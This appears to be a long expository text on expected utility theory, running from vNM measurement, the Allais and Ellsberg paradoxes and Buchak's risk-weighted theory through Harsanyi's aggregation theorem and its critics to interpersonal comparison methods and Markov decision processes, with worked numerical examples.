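The argument measures Dora's utility by assuming that she maximises it, which may look circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised this worry themselves and accepted that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking expectations is legitimate. But the definition can fail, because no set of numbers would fit Dora's choices if her answers ran in a circle or if she refused every gamble that involved the stick. Schwarz compares the method to measuring other things that can't be observed directly, which also relies on assumptions about their observable effects.

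### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

We could have given the stick a utility of 20 and running a utility of 120. Walking comfortably would then be 90 and walking with pain 60. In general, we can replace u with

v = k × u + c,

where k is any positive number and c is any number at all. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, its new expected utility is k times the old one plus c. If one lottery scored higher than another before, it still does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these are the only changes that leave the method intact, so the scale is cardinal.

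Dora's 0.7 therefore means that the step from the stick to walking comfortably is 70 per cent of the step from the stick to running, as measured by the risks she would take. It doesn't mean that walking comfortably is 70 per cent as good as running. Whether the sizes of those steps also measure how much better off she would be is a separate dispute, which became important when John Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism.

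### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists use standard gambles to compare treatments that do different things, such as a drug that prolongs life and an operation that relieves pain. The worst outcome in the gamble is usually death and the best is full health. A respondent imagines living with a chronic illness and says what chance of a complete cure would make her willing to risk immediate death. If she is indifferent between living with the illness and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a cure and a 20 per cent chance of death, a year with the illness has a weight of 0.8. Ten such years count as 10 × 0.8 = 8 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. If someone would rather die than live in a state, that state has a weight below zero.

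Many people find it hard to think about risks of death, so researchers often use a time trade-off. They ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. This question doesn't involve chance, so it can give a different weight from a standard gamble, especially for someone who is very reluctant to risk dying. Multiplying the weight by the number of years assumes that each year matters equally, but a mother who mainly wants to see her daughter finish school might value the years before that more than the years after.

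Suppose a hospital can cure only one of two patients, Ray and Sue, who will each live for ten more years with or without the cure. Ray's choices between gambles imply a weight of 0.8 for a year with his illness, so the cure would gain him 2 QALYs. Sue's choices imply a weight of 0.5 for a year with hers, so she would gain 5. A hospital that maximises QALYs would treat Sue.

But Ray's and Sue's gambles show only where illness falls between death and full health for each of them. If the distance from death to full health is three times as great for Ray as for Sue, his gain is worth 6 in her units and the hospital should treat him. We can't tell from their answers whether it is, because multiplying all of Ray's utilities by three would leave all his choices unchanged. The hospital decided that the distance is the same for everybody when it set death at 0 and full health at 1 for each patient.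 Researchers who average the weights from a survey of the public make the same decision.

There is a good argument for the convention. A public health service may want a year of full health to count equally for every citizen, whether or not they all enjoy it equally. Giving less treatment to people who seemed less keen on life would be unpleasant and probably unworkable. But this is an argument about fairness, much like Bentham's decision to treat people as alike when writing laws for strangers, and nobody has shown by measurement that Ray's and Sue's utilities are on the same scale.

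### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, attacked the axioms of what he called the American school. The best-known objection to independence comes from his work. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which is yours. You can choose between gambles A and B, and separately between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
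|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, since a 10 per cent chance of five million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of one million. Most also prefer C to D, because C makes them millionaires for certain. No utilities fit both choices. Set the utility of $0 at 0. Preferring A to B then means that

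0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million),

while preferring C to D means that

u($1 million) > 0.89 × u($1 million) + 0.10 × u($5 million).

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1 million) from both sides of the second line gives the opposite of the first. In the table, A pays the same as D on tickets 1 to 11, and B pays the same as C. The two pairs differ only on tickets 12 to 100. Both options within each pair pay the same on those tickets, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect the choice.

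One way to rescue the theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and also regrets turning down a certain million. If "$0 and regret" is worse than "$0", her choices no longer conflict with expected utility. This seems true to life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with it. If we can always add another feeling to the description, the theory no longer rules out any choice. Completeness would also require her to rank impossible options, such as a gamble that leaves her regretting that she turned down a certain million nobody had offered her.

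### Caring more about the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts that the Allais choices break independence, but argues they can still be rational. Suppose two coffee drinkers would both rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other values both cups equally but wants to be certain of one, like the person in Broome's example who preferred one sure hour of philosophy to a gamble on two. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same flattening utility curve. Buchak thinks this misdescribes the second drinker, who gives more weight to the worst case.

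In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is her risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious. Suppose the second coffee drinker has this risk function and gives each cup a utility of 1. The coin toss is then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is less than the certain cup.

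The same function can explain the Allais choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2:

- A is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and B is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- C is worth 1, and D is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

She therefore prefers A to B and C to D.

A result by the economist Matthew Rabin adds to the case against explaining all caution by the shape of a utility curve. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse that bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars, though almost nobody is that cautious.

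The most discussed objection to theories like Buchak's is that someone who follows them can change her mind halfway through a plan. Suppose our cautious chooser draws one of 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 give her $1 million at once. Tickets 1 to 11 give her a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she wants to choose the certain million, because that plan amounts to C and the alternative amounts to D. But once she has drawn one of tickets 1 to 11, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the certain million, so she now wants to gamble. Before the draw, she would pay a little to stop herself from gambling.

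Her defenders can answer that she should make a plan and stick to it. That is hard for people who can't bind themselves, but may be easier for a machine whose designers fix its whole plan in advance.

The disagreement matters for AI because the standard designs are based on one side of it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes expected utility as the field's de facto theory of rationality. It points out that an agent built on this theory treats two acts with the same expected utility as equal, even if one has a far wider spread of possible utilities. Such an agent can be cautious about money if its utility curve flattens as Bernoulli's does, but it can't be cautious about utility itself.

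### Unknown probabilities

Dora knew her operation's chance of success. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also uses known probabilities, which they treated as long-run frequencies. They mentioned that one could derive probabilities and utilities together, but did not show how. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how in 1954, and his theorem covers choices in which people have only their own degrees of belief.

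Daniel Ellsberg objected to Savage's version with an example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they think black is less likely than red. The second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

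People seem to prefer bets whose chances they know. One rule that permits this is to judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities consistent with the evidence. If winning $100 has a utility of 1, a bet on red scores 1/3 and a bet on black scores 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" scores 2/3, while one on "red or yellow" scores 1/3.

The rule can be very pessimistic. Suppose the rescue robot knows only that its chance of reaching the flooded house is between 30 and 60 per cent. The trip west is then worth between 36 and 72, while the trip east is worth a certain 50. The robot would value the trip west at 36 and go east, although the middle of the range is 54. A compromise is to use a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, but somebody has to choose the weights.

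### Options that people can't rank

Some people can't say whether they would rather be a soldier or a priest. If they were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher army salary would make them prefer to be a soldier. Often it doesn't, which suggests that they neither prefer one career nor are indifferent between the two, and so their preferences violate completeness.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how to do without completeness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility on all of them. If the functions rank two options differently, she has no preference between them.

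This leaves open what she should choose. Suppose one of her utility functions ranks three careers, from best to worst, as soldier, teacher, priest, and the other ranks them in reverse. Under Aumann's suggestion, she may choose any of the three, because no career beats another on both rankings. A stricter rule allows only options that come top on at least one ranking, which rules out teaching.

Some philosophers reply that there is always a fact about which option is better, and that the person just doesn't know it. She could then assign probabilities to the possible answers and maximise expected utility. This would suit a programmer, who needs the machine to make a choice. But it assumes that such a fact exists, which their opponents deny.

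### Is it irrational to break an axiom?

The Allais and Ellsberg choices show that expected utility theory is often wrong about how people choose. Many of its defenders regard it as a theory of how people *should* choose, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws in its entry on expected utility. On that view, someone who makes the Allais choices has made a mistake, as people do in arithmetic.

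The argument that violating transitivity is a mistake is fairly convincing. If Maurice has a ticket to Rome, he should pay a little to exchange it for staying at home, a little more to exchange that for the mountains, and a little more again to get Rome back. He ends up with the ticket he started with, but less money. But he could reply that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is the mountains, so "home" was not the same outcome each time.

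Completeness is much harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may be unable to decide between two options, and that allowing for this may even be more realistic. They assumed completeness partly because the economics of their day already relied on it.

The deepest disagreement is over independence, and neither side has shown that the other is irrational. The dispute depends partly on what utility is. Many economists hold that utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. On their view, there is no further fact about how much the second coffee drinker values each cup, so a flattening curve can't misdescribe her. Buchak's example succeeds only if how much the drinker values the coffee is a fact separate from her choices between gambles. Ordinary talk about wanting things suggests that it is. But even then, someone who breaks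 independence has to explain why she should make plans that she will later want to abandon.

### One person's unit

The theorem concerns only a single chooser, as von Neumann and Morgenstern emphasised in a footnote and again in their closing remarks on the axioms. They wrote that they had found no basis for comparing different people's utilities.

Bernoulli had also considered only one person at different levels of wealth. He knew that a ducat could mean more to one man than many ducats meant to another who was poorer but more generous, but he put the matter aside. His cousin Nicolas wrote to him in 1732 that he was satisfied with the theory for a man weighing his own prospects. Nicolas thought the case was different for a third person who, somewhat like a judge, had to evaluate other people's prospects fairly, which is what a utilitarian agent has to do.

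## Harsanyi's theorem: adding up different people's utilities

Anyone who chooses on behalf of several people has to decide whose gain is larger. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show this. We can watch what a person buys and which risks she takes, or ask how she feels, but we learn only how her own options compare. Robbins recalled a story in which an official explained Bentham's doctrine to a Brahmin, who objected that he himself was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but knew of no experiment that would prove him wrong. He concluded that interpersonal comparisons are value judgments, which economists may make as citizens but not as scientists.

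Suppose a town council is choosing a building for two residents, Nina and Oscar. Here utility again means strength of preference, measured with gambles:

| | Library | Pool | Cinema | No building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscar | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

So Oscar is indifferent between the pool and a 60 per cent chance of the cinema. The council can't afford the cinema, so it adds up the utilities for the other two buildings and chooses the library, which beats the pool by 1 to 0.6. But doubling all of Oscar's utilities would leave his choices unchanged, and the pool would then win by 1.2 to 1. Oesterheld meets the same problem when he tries to define a utilitarian sum of preferences mathematically in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2018), and sets it aside.

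### The theorem of 1955

The early utilitarians said little about why anyone should add utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument for it in Bentham, only the instruction to do it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took adding utilities for granted. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had abandoned the practice. Abram Bergson proposed replacing the sum with any function of economic and social variables that fitted a person's own ethical judgments. The economist John Harsanyi took up Bergson's proposal in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and argued that a few modest conditions lead back to adding utilities.

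His theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of the planner, meaning whoever chooses for the group. The third premise, called Pareto indifference, is that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too. It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

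where each u is one person's vNM utility and each w is a fixed weight. (Adding a constant to W makes no difference.) These premises alone would allow a spiteful planner with negative weights. To exclude her, we can strengthen the third premise so that she must also prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

The council's choice shows how the proof works. Suppose the planner scores building nothing at 0, the library at a and the cinema at b. Nina and Oscar are both indifferent between the pool and a 60 per cent chance of the cinema, so the planner must be indifferent too. The pool therefore scores 0.6 × b.

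Now imagine a larger building that contains both a library and a cinema and is worth 1 to each of them. The council could toss a coin between the large building and no building, or it could toss a coin between the library and the cinema. Both tosses give each resident an even chance of 1 or 0, so neither of them minds which one the council holds, and the planner can't mind either. Since she maximises expected utility, a toss scores the average of its two outcomes:

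½ × score(large building) + ½ × 0 = ½ × a + ½ × b.

The large building therefore scores a + b, the sum of the planner's scores for pleasing Nina alone and for pleasing Oscar alone. The general proof extends this reasoning to every lottery. By the third premise, the planner's score can depend only on each person's expected utility. When we mix two lotteries, each person's expected utilities and the planner's scores all mix in the same proportion. A function that always behaves this way must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

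The first premise supplies the utilities. The third stops the planner from caring about anything else, such as how the building looks. The second rules out other ways of combining utilities. If the planner multiplied them instead, the large building would score 1 × 1 = 1, while the library and the cinema would each score 0. The first coin toss would then be worth 0.5 and the second 0, although the residents are indifferent between them. She could avoid this by multiplying their *expected* utilities, so that both tosses score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But then a toss between the library and the cinema would be worth more than either building, which violates independence.

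### The weights remain open

A council that gives Nina and Oscar a weight of 1 each chooses the library, while a council that gives Nina 1 and Oscar 2 chooses the pool. Both satisfy every premise, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi shows social welfare must be a weighted sum but does not identify the weights.

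The council also cannot solve the problem by making the weights equal. Doubling Oscar's weight has the same effect as doubling all his utility numbers, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody has put the two residents' utilities on a common scale. Robbins could accept the theorem and still say that the choice between the library and the pool rests on a value judgment.

### An equal chance of being anyone

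Harsanyi's other argument, which he first published in 1953, deals with the weights more directly. He held that moral judgments are the preferences someone would have if she were choosing for a society without knowing which member she would be, with an equal chance of being each. Such an observer faces a lottery. If she maximises expected utility, she values an outcome at

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

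which is the average utility.

Suppose one policy gives nine people a utility of 10 and a tenth person 1, while another gives all ten people 8. The averages are 9.1 and 8, so Harsanyi's observer chooses the first policy. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but thought that people behind a "veil of ignorance" would choose the policy with the best worst outcome, which is the second. Harsanyi objected that nobody who lived by that rule could cross a street. Rawls thought the case was different because his choosers had no basis for assigning probabilities and were making a single choice that would affect their whole lives. But on Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person could rationally choose the second policy even if she knew the probabilities.

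The equal chances fix the weights only if the utilities are already on one scale. When the observer imagines being Oscar, she is supposed to adopt his preferences and rank his options as he does. She still can't tell from this whether it is better to be Oscar with a cinema or Nina with a library. Harsanyi thought people could answer such questions by imagining themselves with another person's circumstances and tastes. His second argument therefore assumes the comparison that Robbins questioned.

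### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that his conclusion is utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's welfare, while the theorem concerns a sum of vNM utilities. Welfare and vNM utility differed for Broome's lover of philosophy, whose utilities for no hours, one hour and two hours were 0, 0.7 and 1, although each hour did her equal good.

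Suppose a planner has two hours to share between two such people. The total good is the same whether she gives each person one hour or gives one person both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Harsanyi's planner, who weights the two people's utilities equally, shares the hours because one hour each gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while giving both to one person gives 1 + 0 = 1. She behaves like a prioritarian, someone who thinks a benefit matters more if it goes to a worse-off person, but only because these people are cautious about their own prospects. It is hard to see why their caution should settle how to divide good things between them.

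Harsanyi defended this by arguing that the risks a person will take for something show how important it is to her. The argument works well for Dora's knee operation, since someone who would risk needing a walking stick for life to be able to run must care a great deal about running. It works less well for someone who is cautious about everything.

Greaves gives a different defence of Harsanyi, and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She tentatively claims that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" did not refer to one definite scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the words didn't settle how much better. If so, there was no precise older theory for Harsanyi to overlook. He proposed a way to make the scale precise and asked whether utilitarianism was true on that scale, which she thinks is all that anyone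 could reasonably ask.

Even if she is right about the words, someone who programs a machine to share out the hours still has to choose a scale, and the two scales lead to different decisions. That choice needs a moral argument, which the theorem does not provide.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticised the premise that the planner should satisfy the axioms. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Una and Vic, who need it equally. The planner is indifferent between treating Una and Vic. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Una. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Vic a fair chance. Harsanyi's premises would also allow a hospital robot to settle every tie in alphabetical order.

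Harsanyi replied that people who choose for others must still follow the rules of rational choice. Another way to defend the axioms is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Vic goes untreated after a fair toss" may be better than "Vic goes untreated because nobody considered him". If so, the toss has better outcomes, and the planner can prefer it without breaking any axiom. This defence works like adding regret to the Allais choices, and it weakens the axioms in the same way.

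Concern for equality also gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the hospital cures both patients or neither. In another version, the toss decides which one of them it cures. Each patient has an even chance of being cured in both versions and is indifferent between them, so the premise requires the planner to be indifferent too. Someone who values equality for its own sake would prefer the first version, because Una and Vic are certain to end up equal. Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject the premise. A utilitarian can answer that equality matters only through its effects on people's welfare. But the proof that the large building scores a + b relied on this kind of comparison, so the proof will not persuade an egalitarian who rejects that answer.

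### Arrow's theorem and the comparisons that avoid it

If the planner knows only how people rank the options, she can't add anything up. She might count votes instead. Suppose three residents have these rankings, from best to worst:

- library, pool, cinema
- pool, cinema, library
- cinema, library, pool

Two of the three people prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the cinema, and two prefer the cinema to the library, so each option loses a majority vote to one of the others.

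In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other voting rule has some comparable fault. Suppose a rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking of at least three options, whatever rankings people hold, and must follow any unanimous preference. Its ranking of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's preferences.

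Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for vNM utilities, even though they contain more information than rankings, if the rule must ignore any rescaling of one person's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this result because it applies to one set of preferences at a time. It doesn't require the weights to follow any pattern when people's preferences change, whereas Arrow's conditions link the group's choices across different sets of preferences.

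Sen and later economists worked out which rules become available as the planner is able to compare people in more ways. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out the results for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources. All the rules in the table follow unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and treat people alike:

| What the planner can compare | Example | Rules available |
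|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Una would risk more for a cure than for a holiday | None |
| Levels, but only in order | Una is worse off than Vic | Judge each outcome by one position, such as the worst-off person |
| Gains and losses | Una gains twice as much as Vic | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Both of the last two | The average, with or without an adjustment for inequality |

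In the second row, the planner could also look only at the best-off or the median person. Only Rawls's rule remains if she also assumes that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.

Even in the first row, she can rank options by multiplying people's gains over a fixed benchmark, such as everyone getting nothing. This rule comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. It requires her to give up part of the independence condition, because the ranking now depends on the benchmark. The choice of scales doesn't affect the ranking, since tripling one person's scale triples every product.

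Hall and colleagues apply these rules to solar panels that produce more power than the local grid can take. Suppose the grid can accept 4 kilowatts from two households whose panels could supply 6 and 2. If each lost kilowatt does the same harm to either household, their total loss is the same however the operator divides the 4 lost kilowatts. An operator who minimizes the largest loss cuts each household by 2, so the second household supplies nothing. An operator who uses Nash's rule, with no supply as the benchmark, accepts 2 from each, because 2 × 2 is the largest possible product. She can apply this rule without knowing how much a lost kilowatt harms either household.

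That is an advantage when people's costs are private. But somebody has to choose the benchmark. Peitler and Schlag also point out that Nash's solution doesn't maximise any social preference that satisfies the vNM axioms. The planner avoids comparing people by giving up Harsanyi's second premise.

### Putting people on one scale

Planners who still want to add up people's utilities need a common scale. The simplest method, relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 before adding. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions by weakening different parts of Arrow's conditions. One sets 0 and 1 using only the options currently available, while the other also includes options that are possible but not available now.

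The two versions can rank the same options differently. If the council considers only the library and the pool, Oscar's utility for the pool becomes 1 and the two buildings tie. If it includes the cinema that it can't afford, his utility for the pool is 0.6 and the library wins. Peitler and Schlag give a more alarming example with five children. In one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the list contains only these options, the extra toy adds 1 to the utility of each of the four, and the extra toys beat the cure by 4 to 1. If the list also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to each of the four's utility, and the cure wins.

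The longer list clearly gives the better answer here, but someone has to write it. Hall and colleagues show that a tie between two options can break when people change their minds only about a third option. The method also assumes that the distance between best and worst is the same for everyone, as the hospital did with Ray and Sue, so someone who hardly cares what the council builds has as much influence as someone whose life depends on it.

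Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The planner divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Across the library, the pool and the cinema, the standard deviations are about 0.47 for Nina and 0.41 for Oscar. After the division, the library is worth 2.12 to Nina and the cinema is worth 2.43 to Oscar. If the council could afford the cinema, it should build the cinema under this method, whereas the cinema and the library would tie under 0–1 normalisation.

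The fault of this method is that adding duplicate options can change the result. Suppose an architect submits five designs for the cinema, and each resident likes all five equally. The list now has seven options, which changes the standard deviations. The library is worth 2.86 to Nina and each cinema is worth 2.82 to Oscar, so the council should build the library, even though nothing about the buildings or the residents' feelings has changed. The planner could weight the options to correct for duplicates, but then she has to decide which options count as the same.

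Harsanyi's method for comparing people's utilities was to imagine changing places with them. We do this when we give a concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it more, and we are often right. But two careful people can imagine being the same person and reach different conclusions, with no way to check who is right. They may also project their own tastes onto that person. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree because he thought human psychology was basically alike. This is plausible for how people experience severe pain, but much less so for how much they enjoy opera.

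The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth suggested measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. This unit doesn't depend on gambles or a list of options. If each of these increases counts as 1 for everybody, we can add them up across people. Ng uses this idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend interpersonal comparisons against economists who reject them. But people may differ in how small a change they can notice. If Otto can distinguish 20 noticeable steps between a poor meal and a superb one, while Petra can distinguish only 10, the improvement counts twice as much for Otto. He may get more pleasure from it, or he may just be better at telling meals apart.

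Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, takes the weights from people's concern for each other. Someone who gives to one charity and not another has already made a rough comparison, and a planner could combine many such comparisons. Mori separates what people want for themselves from what they want for others. The planner adds up only the first kind of utility, so that someone with many well-wishers doesn't have her gains counted again through them. The second kind affects only the weights. Each person's weight is the geometric mean of the weights that everyone, including herself, puts on her. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.)

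In Mori's example, three people weigh one another as follows. The names are added here:

| | Weight on Rosa | Weight on Sam | Weight on Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Tessa | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planner | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Now suppose a policy leaves Rosa 17 worse off and Sam and Tessa each 16 better off. Rosa cares about the others as much as herself, so she values it at −17 + 16 + 16 = 15. Sam and Tessa each value it at −17 + 16 + 2 = 1. All three want the policy, but the planner values it at −17 + 8 + 8 = −1 and rejects it. Mori accepts such results and gives up the rule that planners must follow unanimous preferences.

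Mori considers prejudice a more serious problem. If many people care less about members of some race or class, the planner will give those members less weight. Someone with a large family may also count for more than someone who is alone. Because these weights would come from observable choices, they answer part of Robbins's objection. But they would measure how much people care about Sam, rather than how much Sam gains, which is what a utilitarian wants to know.

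### When people disagree about the chances

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show what can happen when they don't. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1, and he wants to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to 1 − 5 = −4. A planner who adds utilities should therefore stop the duel, even though this overrides the two men's unanimous preference.

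The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, since the gentlemen agree on what to do only because they disagree about who will win. He had proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs. A planner who maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference then generally has to adopt the preferences of a single person, the "dictator". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Mongin objects that the Pareto principle applies equally whether people share reasons or only a conclusion.

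Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit Harsanyi's third premise to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. The planner's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. She must choose both sets of weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, separate utilities from probabilities in a similar way by respecting unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable. Mori also derives this separation from a version of the rule that planners should defer to people on matters that affect only those people.

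These results make moral sense. A planner may have a duty to defer to Oscar about whether he likes swimming, but not about whether the pool's roof will hold.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) let each person have several utility functions and withhold judgment whenever those functions conflict. People compare lotteries with known probabilities. The paper adds a new condition that if nobody thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't think so either. The planner must then have several utility functions of her own. However one function is picked from each person, one of the planner's functions must be a weighted sum of those picked. This is a looser form of Harsanyi's conclusion, and it prevents the planner from ignoring a point of view that everyone finds plausible.

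The same condition has a much worse effect when people are unsure of the probabilities. In most cases, only one person's tastes can then count, as Kurata and Nakamura (2026) report in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. They trace the problem to spurious unanimity, which can now arise even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities. Suppose both gentlemen in the duel think that the first man's chance of winning could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent the first man would gain from fighting, and at 10 per cent the second man would. Neither can say that calling off the duel is at least as good as fighting, so under the condition the planner can't say it either. But on an equally weighted sum, fighting scores −4 at every probability, so she should say that calling it off is at least as good. To satisfy the condition, she would have to weight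 the two men so that fighting came out better at some probability in the range. For that to happen at 90 per cent, for example, she would have to give the first man more than 11 times the second man's weight.

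## Planning by expected utility when outcomes are uncertain

A doctor called Jill has three drugs for her patient John's unpleasant skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The philosopher Frank Jackson used this case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991).

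In this section, utility means how good an outcome is for someone. Suppose relief is worth 80 to John, a cure 100 and death −1,000, and that drug A is certain to work. (In Jackson's version it is only very likely to.) Drugs B and C each have an expected utility of

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450,

so Jill should prescribe A. Yet she knows for certain that A is not the best drug for John. If only actual consequences matter, she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, but she can't follow that advice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, we would blame her for prescribing B even if she got lucky and it cured him.

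Jill would also be wrong to choose the drug most likely to be best, because she has to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose she becomes 90 per cent sure that B is the cure. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10, which is still far below 80.

### Paying to find out

Now suppose a laboratory test can identify the cure, but the discomfort and delay would lower John's utility by 5. If Jill runs the test and then prescribes the cure, the result is worth 100 − 5 = 95, which is 15 more than prescribing A at once. The information is worth 20 to John, so the test would be worth running if it lowered his utility by any amount less than that.

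By itself, the test only makes John 5 worse off. Its value depends on what Jill does afterwards. If she ran it and prescribed A anyway, the result would be worth 75. So she can't score each act on its immediate effects alone when deciding whether to test. She needs a plan, such as "test, then prescribe the drug that the test identifies". AI researchers call a complete plan of this kind a policy, which specifies what an agent should do in every situation it may meet.

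Information is useful to Jill only if it could change what she does. Suppose the test is right 95 per cent of the time. The drug it picks out would then have an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45, which is lower than A's, so she would still prescribe A. The test is worth doing only if it is right more than about 98.6 per cent of the time.

### Markov decision processes

Planners usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

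- a set of states the agent may be in
- the acts available in each state
- the probability that each act will lead from one state to another
- a reward, which is a number for each such step.

The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the act and the present state, not on how the agent got to that state.

The value of a state, V(s), is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from that state onwards. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

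V(s) = max over acts a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)].

Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is its probability if the agent does a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. An act's score is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states by probability. The best act is the one with the highest score.

In Jill's case, the states describe what she knows. She starts out not knowing which drug is the cure. The test takes her either to a state where she knows B is the cure or to one where she knows C is. Prescribing any drug ends the problem, and the final state has a value of 0.

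We solve the equation backwards. If Jill knows that B is the cure, her options are worth 80, 100 and −1,000, so that state has a value of 100. The state in which she knows that C is the cure also has a value of 100. At the start, her options are:

| Act | Score |
|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 80 |
| Prescribe B | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450 |
| Prescribe C | 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 100 = −450 |
| Test | −5 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

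The starting state therefore has a value of 95, and the best policy begins with the test.

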